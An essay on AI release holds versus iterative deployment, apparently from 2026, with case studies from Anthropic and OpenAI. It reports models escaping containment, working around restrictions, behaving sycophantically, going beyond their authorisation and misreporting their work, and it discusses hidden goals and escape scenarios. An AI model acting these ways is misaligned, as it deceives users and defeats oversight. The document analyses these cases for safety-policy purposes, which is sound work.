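# Mandatory release holds and learning from the real-world use of AI models

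## What are a release hold and iterative deployment?

A release hold is a rule that keeps a finished AI model from the public for a set period or until a review is complete. Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing one model after another, watching how people use and misuse each, and applying the lessons to safeguards and later models. The two conflict because developers can't observe how the public uses a model before its release. If they learn to make the next model safer mainly from the public's use of the current one, a hold also delays those lessons.

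The downside of a release hold depends on what a developer can learn before the public release. A frontier model, one at or near the highest capability available at the time, now has many users before the public gets access.

### From training to general release

In April 2026, the American company Anthropic described a language model called Claude Mythos Preview. The model went through most of the usual steps, which Anthropic documented in a system card, the long technical report that developers publish about a new model.

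The developer first trains the model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well, and then trains it further to behave as an assistant. Anthropic took snapshots of Mythos Preview during training and kept a "helpful only" version without safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that block dangerous use. At this stage, a developer can see what the model can do, how fast it is improving, and what someone could get out of it if the safeguards failed.

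Pre-release testing overlaps with training. Evaluators set the model tasks and score the results, and red-teamers try to make it fail. Anthropic ran many tests of its own on Mythos Preview and gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to look for dangers such as skill at cyberattacks, help with weapons and loss of human control. Tests can only cover what somebody thought to test. Mythos Preview had also reached the top of the scale on many of the objectively scored tests, so Anthropic had to rely instead on noisy trend lines and on the impressions of staff who had been using the model.

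Those staff were its first real users. Anthropic opened an early version to wide internal use on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of its alignment, or whether it acted as its developers intended. This was the company's first such review, and it was held because the model would be working inside Anthropic's own systems and could damage them.

Internal use shows a developer how a model behaves on long, real tasks, which can differ a lot from its behavior in tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by the company's staff exposed failures that its existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, strengthened the safeguards and then let staff back in. This stage can last for months, and GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, according to *Internal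 Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). But internal use covers some kinds of use much more than others. Anthropic listed coding, data generation and other work by AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) as the heavy internal uses of Mythos Preview. A company's engineers also have little reason to attack the model or use it for fraud.

In a limited release, selected outsiders get access to a model under conditions set by the developer or a government. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, and its terms restricted them to cybersecurity work. This kind of release lets the developer see how the model works in other people's systems when outside experts use it. The conditions that make the release safer also limit what the developer can learn from it. Anthropic moved its tests of user wellbeing and political bias to an appendix,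 explaining that so few people would be using the model.

Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic decided against general release, in which any customer may use a model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a later model of the same class, to everyone and offered the same underlying model, with fewer restrictions, to selected groups as Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described how Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic knew that this would affect harmless requests too. In its launch post, it called the safeguards stricter than ideal and said it planned to reduce the false alarms after launch, when ordinary users would be sending many ordinary questions.

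A developer can therefore offer general and limited release of the same model at the same time. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI planned a similar split for its Astra model.

The sequence is much the same across companies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account of the document. Public release sharply increases the number and variety of users, tasks and settings at once, and some of those users try to make the model do harm. It also lets the developer compare many accounts and spot misuse that would look innocent in any one of them.

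### Three kinds of release hold

Release holds differ most in what happens if the reviewer does nothing.

Under a fixed waiting period, the model is released when the period ends, regardless of what anyone has found, unless someone has separate authority to stop it. The developer can plan around a known date, and the public loses a known number of days of use. Outsiders gain time to test the model or repair the systems it might attack.

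A review with a deadline gives an authority until a certain date to object or set conditions. If it does neither, the developer may release the model. The 30-day review window in the United States works this way. The deadline limits the delay, but an agency with too few skilled staff may let dangerous models through because it runs out of time.

Requiring approval without setting a deadline reverses the default. The model stays on hold until the reviewer acts, so a slow agency has the same effect as a ban. Iterative deployment also becomes impossible if the reviewer requires evidence that can only come from ordinary users, because the model can't reach those users without approval. The rule works only if the reviewer accepts evidence that a developer can gather before release.

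Companies also impose holds on themselves, which usually end when a condition is met rather than on a set date. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model, and the Science Media Centre published *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. A mandatory hold differs in that the company cannot lift it alone, even if a rival's launch tempts it to.

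### A hold on training

A release hold delays a model's external release, but on its own it doesn't stop the developer from using the model internally or training a successor, perhaps with the held model's help. It restricts only the stage that outsiders can see best. Most existing law has the same gap. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that legal duties apply mainly when a company releases a system externally.

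A training hold stops the development of the next model or sets conditions on it. OpenAI's framework also contains one, which requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training efforts in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. The company again paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October (dates from 日本時事新聞), after an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot over the internet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that works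 by trial and reward.

Training holds and release holds have opposite effects on learning from use. During a training hold, people keep using the models already on the market, so evidence accumulates while work on the next model is paused. A release hold delays the evidence from use of the held model while developers continue work on its successor. Someone who believes in iterative deployment can consistently support training holds and oppose release holds.

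### Where iterative deployment came from

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator far larger than its predecessor. It withheld the full model at first because it feared malicious use, then released it in stages. No serious harm followed, and OpenAI came to use the episode as its standard example of how its thinking changed.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, explains the reasoning behind iterative deployment. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do all mental work at least as well as a person, to arrive in one jump. Developers could then only rehearse for the jump, by treating today's weak systems with far more caution than they needed. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with lessons from each applying to the next, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It also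 says that iterative deployment gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit from the systems. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, called the worry over GPT-2 misplaced in *Our principles* but credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment.

That history is in dispute. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, praised most of the 2025 statement but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that the concerns about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, because nobody knew in 2019 what the model would do in the world, and OpenAI found out while it could still stop. He sees GPT-2 as already a case of iterative deployment, with holding a model back for a time as part of the method, and this seems the better reading.

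### The dispute

Critics of release holds argue that no fixed set of tests can anticipate what the public will do with a model. About two years after first opening its models to outside developers in June 2020, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. Critics say it is better to discover unexpected misuse while models are weak enough for the damage to be small, and that a hold leaves it undiscovered while the company builds a stronger model.

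The case for a hold is that some releases cause harm that learning from them afterward can't undo. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi argues that giving Mythos Preview to anyone with a credit card would have handed attackers unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software. Lessons from earlier models also don't carry over reliably, since a new model may be different enough that the old precautions stop working, and that is when a mistake would do the most harm.

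Both sides accept limits to their positions. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment of current models with proper precautions, as long as developers use it partly to learn when to stop. Altman expects that companies and governments will at times have to solve serious safety problems before going further. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI says it may one day restrict a risky model to trusted users or closed settings. The two sides still disagree about when to hold back, who decides, and how much knowledge a developer gives up by waiting.

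### Why some releases cannot be undone

Mowshowitz's argument about GPT-2 assumes that a company can stop, which depends on how it releases the model. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet without receiving its weights. The developer can therefore record what people ask, tighten a filter overnight, cut off an abusive customer or shut the service down. For example, Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

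Once a model's weights can be downloaded, anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, copy it and pass it on, and the developer cannot shut it off. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, writes that developers can hardly track the misuse of such models and that users can more easily weaken or disable safety controls such as content filters. Weights can also leak before the developer means to publish them. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release.

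Shutting down a hosted model does not take back a working cyberattack it has already written, or erase a rival model trained on its answers. But it does stop further harm, so the general release of a hosted model is something like an experiment that the developer can end. Nobody can reverse the publication of a model's weights, so a hold before publication is the last chance to act on what testing has found.

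How a model is released also affects who learns about it. With a hosted model, the developer collects the evidence and outside researchers see little beyond the model's answers. With downloadable weights, as Solaiman notes, outsiders can study the model much more thoroughly, but the developer can no longer see most of what users do. In iterative deployment as OpenAI describes it, the company watches how the model is used and adjusts its safeguards, which mostly assumes that the model is hosted.

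A developer of a hosted model has several options between keeping it in the laboratory and offering it to everyone, and each yields some evidence. The harm a release hold does to safety therefore depends on which evidence a developer can get only from general release, rather than from tests, its own staff or a few chosen customers.

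## Why might real-world use be needed to make AI safe, and when does that reasoning fail?

Advocates of iterative deployment rarely write their argument out in full. OpenAI came close in its 2025 statement, arguing that developers make each new system safer by studying the one already in use. A year later Altman gave a broader version. Society has to meet each level of capability, understand it and adapt, he wrote, because "society and technology co-evolve, and that requires time". To get from there to the claim that a release hold makes AI less safe, one needs at least five premises:

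1. Testers can't foresee every way that people will use a model, or every way it will fail.
2. Each model resembles the one before closely enough for lessons to carry over.
3. When a model fails in use, somebody notices.
4. The failure leaves people able to put things right.
5. Developers act on what they have seen, and do so in time for the next model.

All five conditions have to hold for the particular failure, so the argument can be sound for some dangers and not others. OpenAI hedges on some of the conditions. It calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and Altman wrote of iterative deployment, "We do not mean this as our only safety strategy".

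### Can testers foresee how a model will fail?

Tests alone probably can't reveal everything a model will do, and this premise of the argument for real-world use has the best evidence behind it. OpenAI concluded in July 2026 that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", after its staff tried out a model built for very long tasks. It found that improving a model's results on tests drawn from the trial's failures also led to safer behaviour in later use.

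OpenAI counted the episode as support for iterative deployment, but the failures came from limited, monitored use inside the company, which a release hold permits. The episode is good evidence that developers need some real use, but weak evidence that this use must be public. The argument for public release has to depend on what a company's staff wouldn't do or notice, such as running a scam with the model or relying on it for emotional support during a bad month.

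### Do lessons carry over to the next model?

OpenAI's statement assumes that AI improves continuously, which Mowshowitz calls far too strong an assumption on his blog, thezvi. He already sees several plausible jumps, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1, because each opened up new kinds of use. He expects greater capability to make old safeguards fail and failures more dangerous at the same time, so a developer who judges the danger by the harm seen so far would react too late.

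Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, defended the continuous view in autumn 2025 in response to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, it will kill everyone. Barak expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with longer and more important work. On this view, researchers don't have to go straight from stopping a chatbot that gives out drug recipes to stopping an AI takeover. They face a series of problems and apply what they learned from the earlier ones to the next. He also doubts that an alignment technique could work one day and fail completely after one more training run.

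His critics replied that a gradual change can have an abrupt effect, and one of them pointed to growth rates. If each event sets off *r* more events on average, and *r* is below 1, a chain starting with one event contains 1/(1 − *r*) events on average. That is 10 events when *r* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. At 1.01 the average is infinite, so a small change in the rate has produced a different kind of outcome. Nobody knows whether AI has a threshold like this, though a model that can improve its own successors is the obvious candidate.

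Evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. According to OpenAI, its earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, while the model built for long tasks often kept looking for a way around it. Controls that checked one action at a time missed sequences in which each step looked acceptable. As Mowshowitz would predict, an ordinary gain in persistence made a whole type of safeguard inadequate. But OpenAI also caught the problem while it was small and built a monitor for whole sequences, as Barak would predict.

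OpenAI's descriptions of the technology have become harder to reconcile with the continuous view. In September 2026 OpenAI cited "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" to explain why its safety arguments can't yet be as rigorous as those for aviation. Altman expects the behaviour of new models to become "increasingly difficult to predict". This unpredictability supports the premise that testers can't foresee everything, but weakens the premise that lessons carry over from one model to the next. If testing a new model can't predict what it will do, it's hard to see why users' experience with the previous model should predict it much better.

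Developers have some control over how well lessons from one model apply to the next, because they choose how much the models differ. A release hold with no limit on training widens the gap between the models the public has used and those the laboratory is building, which is a fair objection to such holds. Training more slowly would narrow that gap.

### What if nobody notices the failure?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that most of the danger lies where the cycle of building, finding problems and fixing them breaks down. He thinks that where the cycle works, we'd probably be fine without special effort, because customers complain and engineers fix bugs. The most basic way the cycle can break is that a problem stays hidden.

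His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that rate well. Training removes errors that the raters can spot, but where they can't spot them, it favours answers that look right, including those with well-hidden faults. The next version then seems to have fewer faults, and the developer has less to learn from. He also imagines someone asking a very capable model to design a fusion reactor. The design works and the customer is happy, but nobody thought to ask whether it could be turned into a bomb. Asking wouldn't be enough either, because a person who can't check the model's reasons can't tell whether its reassurance is true.

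A reply in the same discussion accused Wentworth of a false choice between a cycle that works and one that fails, since human feedback fixes some problems and hides others. The reply proposed thinking instead of a scale of how well the cycle works, with some point on it above which we survive. On this view, partial learning moves us up the scale, and finding particular failures early leaves time to develop better methods. Wentworth answered that the middle of the scale is too narrow to matter, and he put the chance that this cycle fails to align human-level AI at close to 1. The reply seems right on at least this point, that his analogies show how learning can go wrong but don't justify near certainty that it will.

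If ordinary use can't reveal a fault, as the hidden-failure argument assumes, releasing a model early provides no more evidence about that fault than holding it back. Work that makes the fault visible would help, for example research on reading a model's internal processing. A hold gives time for that work, but this helps only if someone does it.

Faults that a model conceals on purpose are even harder to find. Barak and his colleagues found some tendency in existing models to pursue covert goals. He expects that if developers fail to remove it, people will see bad consequences well before any model could take over, because current systems do nothing perfectly and so are unlikely to hide perfectly. One of his co-authors disagreed, arguing that models are getting better at recognising tests and that companies have commercial reasons to train against each misbehaviour they catch. The observed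 rate would then fall to zero and look like progress, whether or not the underlying tendency had changed.

Another participant offered a toy calculation in which a model's estimate of its chance of escaping human control rises by one percentage point a day, and the model tries to escape only when the estimate reaches 23%. For 22 days it behaves perfectly, and its users learn nothing about the danger, however many there are. A very careful company might trick a copy of the model into overestimating its chance by five points. The copy would then try to escape on day 18, with a real 18% chance of success, so the test itself would be very dangerous.

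Barak answered that there will be many copies of many companies' models, and some will get caught even if all of them calculate correctly. This reply is stronger if the copies slip up independently than if they share the same training and so the same blind spots. He also complained that no evidence can change his opponents' position, because they dismiss every encouraging result as coming from models too weak to matter. The complaint has some force against the toy calculation, which predicts good behaviour until the disaster. But the scenario could still be true, and models' good behaviour with users remains poor evidence for or against it.

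### Failures that must not happen once

In most engineering, a company can recall a product that fails, find the cause and sell a better one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence removes this option, since the people who would learn from the failure would be dead. They compare the problem to testing a colleague, Bob, as a future dictator by making him pretend dictator of a town. Bob may behave well because the townspeople can still throw him out, so the test reveals little about what he would do with an army.

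Barak replied that there will be a long succession of Bobs, each with a little more real power than the last. He finds it unlikely that they would all seem perfectly helpful until one of them ran everything. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to competing companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one below, the top rung kills everyone, and nobody knows where the top is. Barak objects that experience with AI so far doesn't look like this, but a climber's experience would be fine on every rung except the last. The dispute is over whether harm grows gradually with capability, so that companies would see signs of danger before they reached the top rung.

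People tend to confuse the claim that certain failures can't be allowed to happen even once with the claim that nothing learned beforehand will help prevent them. It seems sensible to accept the first and reject the second, because experiments on weaker models can teach a great deal about which methods work, and those methods usually carry over to stronger models. But nothing forces a company to learn from those experiments before it goes ahead with a stronger model.

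The risk of an irreversible catastrophe also accumulates over successive generations of models. If each generation carried a 2% risk, the chance of getting through 20 generations without a catastrophe would be about 67% (0.98^20). Lessons from real-world use that only hold the risk steady therefore aren't enough. If each generation's lessons halved the risk, the total would stay below 4% however many generations followed. Iterative deployment could in principle achieve this, but only if the lessons help prevent the catastrophe itself, and a drop in everyday complaints wouldn't show that they did.

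This reasoning can fail even without an AI takeover. Altman gives the example of models that make it easier to create a new pathogen. In a 2025 statement, OpenAI acknowledged that some risks may become unacceptable even given the benefits, and suggested that it could then release things its AI has made without releasing the AI itself. For instance, a company could sell a drug that its model designed. Patients would benefit, but the developer would learn almost nothing about how the public would use the model.

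The argument for iterative deployment depends on failures being repairable, meaning that people can remove the cause and stop the harm from spreading. This is easier with a hosted model than with published weights. A repairable failure can still be terrible for the person who suffers it, such as someone whose medical records leak.

### Models close to automating AI research

One exchange with Barak concerned models that can do AI research themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its "Critical" threshold for this ability at a model that can fully automate the work and so improve itself. Barak's co-author asked what iterative deployment would look like for a model just below that threshold. Looking for failures in the real world is tolerable when models are weak, but the co-author wrote that it would be very surprising if this were still true for a model that can almost improve itself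 without help.

Barak argued elsewhere in the debate that self-improvement will be gradual too. For a true runaway, each model would have to need only a fraction *c* of its predecessor's computation. Even if *c* were one half, and the first model took 8 months to train, the next would take 4 months, the one after that 2, and the whole endless series 16 months, so the runaway wouldn't happen overnight. In 2025 he saw little sign of AI heading towards a runaway, since big gains in efficiency usually depend on new hardware.

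His figures are less reassuring for anyone who hopes to learn from users. If it took three months to release a model, collect evidence and fix the problems it revealed, the developer would have the lessons from the first model before finishing the second. But the lessons from the second would arrive a month after the third was finished, and the developer would fall further behind with each later model.

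The prospect has also come closer since that debate. OpenAI says its AI agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). In *An Alien Mind* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Mowshowitz's commentary on that essay, also titled *An Alien Mind* (2026), summarised him as expecting self-improving AI within a few years and promising that OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling if it had to. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might also meet the "Critical" threshold.

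Public release would do little to reveal how an automated AI researcher might go wrong, because hardly any customers train frontier models. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) lists among its goals building such a researcher and iterating with it on alignment, so the learning would take place inside the laboratory.

A release hold wouldn't prevent this danger either, and it might make part of it worse. Barak sees risk in a future without competition, where a company uses its best models only internally. A long hold makes that future more likely by keeping everyone else from knowing what the company has. This problem seems to deserve more attention than the usual complaint about lost user feedback, though a government could also address it by giving outside inspectors access.

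### Do developers act on what they see?

OpenAI moved resources into safety work during its training pause in August 2026, Heath reported. The warning that prompted the pause came from a model that the public had never used.

How much evidence a company requires before acting matters as much as its willingness to act. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argued that the company's 2025 statement tilts it towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune. Early warnings are rarely incontrovertible, so a company using that standard could collect them for years without changing course. Several of Barak's critics said this was already happening: failures were growing, and companies were patching each one without fixing the underlying problem. Barak agreed that this could happen. He expects humanity to get many chances to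 make AI safe, but thinks it could fail to use any of them.

Releasing a model can also shorten the time available to apply lessons from its use. Mowshowitz argues that the main effect of ChatGPT was to set off a rush of interest and investment in AI, and that rivals can learn from a released model by copying its outputs. If a release makes the next, more dangerous models arrive sooner, it loses some of its value for safety, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

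By late 2026 OpenAI was proposing that developers of the most capable systems show evidence of safety before advancing, whereas iterative deployment produces much of that evidence afterwards. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also proposed that progress past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of imposing no limits. He may be right if developers decide for themselves what is sufficient.

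### Which risks the argument covers

The argument works best for failures that many users run into, that someone will recognise and report, and that the developer can fix centrally. Needless refusals, bad everyday advice and small-scale fraud on a hosted model mostly meet these conditions. Public use is plausibly the best source of evidence about these failures, so a hold sets back safety, at least if the developer would act on what it learned.

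The argument for learning from real-world use only partly applies to slow harms. If people gradually become dependent on a chatbot, or lose a skill they no longer practise, no test lasting a few weeks is likely to show it, so real-world use may be the only way to find out. By then the harm may have spread widely, and several newer models may be on sale. Neither a short hold nor an early release would reveal such harms in time to prevent them. Following the same users for a long time would probably help more than either.

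The argument for learning from real-world use mostly fails for concealed misbehaviour and for disasters that people can't reverse. Developers have to find out whether a model would help with pathogens or try to evade control through tests, weaker models and closely monitored use, because public use might reveal the problem only by causing the harm. For cyberattacks, the argument depends on scale. Defenders can repair the damage from a few attacks and learn from them, but they may not be able to repair the damage from thousands at once, so it could be reckless to offer everyone a capability that is safe to study among a hundred users.

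## Which failures did testing miss and public use reveal?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Public use should be good at catching a failure that so many people run into, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) then explained how the fault had got past every check before launch.

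### How GPT-4o's flattery passed the tests

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch. To make each update, its researchers try many small changes to the training separately and combine the promising ones into a single model. During reinforcement learning, reward signals score the model's answers for things like correctness, safety and whether users like them. The weight on each signal affects how the model behaves.

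The April update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes reward answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Data from public use therefore helped cause the failure.

OpenAI then checked the model in several ways. Automated tests of its maths, coding and conversation generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Expert staff also chatted with the model, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their ratings and habits.

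In the A/B test, people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though several worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no launch test measured it. The company gave the favourable test results more weight than a few testers' unease and launched the new version, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

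The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even five days exposed many people to the new version. Besides flattering users, it had fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and OpenAI acknowledged that this could affect their mental health.

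Supporters of iterative deployment can fairly say that the public exposed in a weekend what the company's tests had missed, but the A/B test was real use too. It measured whether people liked the answers, which favours a flattering model, so a larger trial with the same measure would probably have produced the same favourable result with more confidence. The fault affected the model's general manner rather than only rare cases, so someone who read a few hundred conversations looking for flattery would probably have found it.

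General release may have helped mainly by letting people complain in their own words, since in the trial they could do little more than press thumbs up or thumbs down. This is a guess, because OpenAI mentions early usage, internal signals and user feedback without saying which was decisive. A hold might have prevented the episode if someone with authority had taken the uneasy testers seriously, but a month's hold with the same tests would have changed nothing.

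OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes run an opt-in "alpha" phase with users who want to give direct feedback. OpenAI could do all of this during a release hold, at least if the hold allows limited release. The company still expects its tests to lag behind what it learns from real-world use, particularly on subtle matters such as tone.

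### People in distress

OpenAI also learned from the episode that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) quantified part of this use by estimating how many users showed signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, noted that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, so the small percentages represent large numbers of people.

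| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows don't add up to a total. The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs, while the figure for messages also counts implicit ones.

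OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially, because rare conditions are hard to count. A detector that is wrong about very few people can still give a misleading total. In a hypothetical case where 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis, a detector that finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else will flag about 0.07% of all users, and more than two in five of those will be false alarms.

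The percentages also describe the users, not how well the model answered them. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts occur in every society, and the figures don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. OpenAI did estimate that, after an update to its newer model, GPT-5, the rate of answers falling short of its standards dropped by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, by 65% in those about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. It didn't publish the starting rates, so a 65% drop could mean going from one bad answer in ten to about one in 29, or from one in 1,000 to about one in 2,900.

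The company's tests before and after the update are more informative. For each of the three areas, it assembled more than 1,000 difficult conversations and scored the models automatically. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 77% of the conversations about suicide and self-harm, 50% of those about emotional reliance and 27% of those about other mental health problems. The updated version scored 91%, 97% and 92%. OpenAI had picked cases that models were likely to get wrong, which partly explains the older version's low scores. Still, the older version did best in the one area where the company had longstanding safety tests. OpenAI added the other two areas to its standard tests only in October.

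Clinicians also found that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, depending on the area. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of judgements, so even experts would not give a developer a fully consistent standard.

Detection was slow here. OpenAI published the figures almost three years after it opened ChatGPT to the public. In its May review, the company said its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of its launch checks, and it released GPT-5 in August before that changed. By late October, the Australian Psychological Society had reported that the family of an American high school student was suing, alleging that ChatGPT had guided the teenager to take his own life; if that is true, later updates can't undo the harm.

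OpenAI could hardly have estimated the percentages without public use, but it didn't need them to know that some people in a mental health crisis would talk to a chatbot. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work in 2025, some by writing ideal answers to difficult messages, and they could have done much of that before a launch. Real use probably contributed more to the tests of long conversations. OpenAI based these on real situations, choosing the ones most likely to go wrong, and estimates that its latest models stay reliable in over 95% of them.

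### Wrong answers about voting

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search. Researchers asked the products popular questions about candidates and voting rules in 63 close races, using the exact wording of Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers more than 150,000 answers. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics stated a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day.

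One in three of Claude's answers on voting was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Claude and Copilot together produced three quarters of the clear errors. Gardner published these results on 26 October, about a week before the vote, leaving the companies little time to act on them.

Developers had plenty of notice that chatbots gave wrong answers about elections. In a 2024 test, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, a majority of the testers rated about half of the chatbots' answers inaccurate. One model, Meta's Llama 2, answered that Californians could vote by text message, which no American state allows. In May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. *Voters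 Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September on a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. These tests used different questions and standards, so they can't show whether the chatbots were improving.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicised partnerships to supply their chatbots with reliable election information. But *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) described significant errors when *The Washington Post* asked six chatbots for guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist. The chatbots often made mistakes by citing inaccurate websites that seemed to be partly AI-generated.

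Outsiders found these errors by testing public products, the only ones they could access, so it would be a stretch to say that public use revealed them. Ordinary users are badly placed to notice a wrong deadline because they asked without knowing the date, and a confident answer with a citation looks the same whether or not it is right. Someone who later misses the deadline may never connect this to the chatbot, let alone report the mistake to its developer.

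A test before launch would have caught some of these errors but not all, because voting rules and web pages change, and an answer that was right in June can be wrong in October. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) ran its own test of 2,400 answers in 10 states, which it chose partly because their election rules had recently changed or might soon change. A product like this needs checking for as long as people use it, and a release hold cannot replace that.

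Developers could make chatbots refuse to discuss voting, which is safer than giving voters the wrong date, but voters would still have to find the right date elsewhere. Gardner found that the products gave no usable answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

### The model that OpenAI's own tests stopped

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". She also faulted how it told users about the work it had done. The same article cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive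 than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that it also tended to go beyond a request without checking back for further directions.

OpenAI found a serious behavioural fault in GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had used the model. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributed the concerns to the company's own researchers. In 2025, OpenAI staff had also sensed that something was wrong with a model that otherwise scored well, but the company released it anyway.

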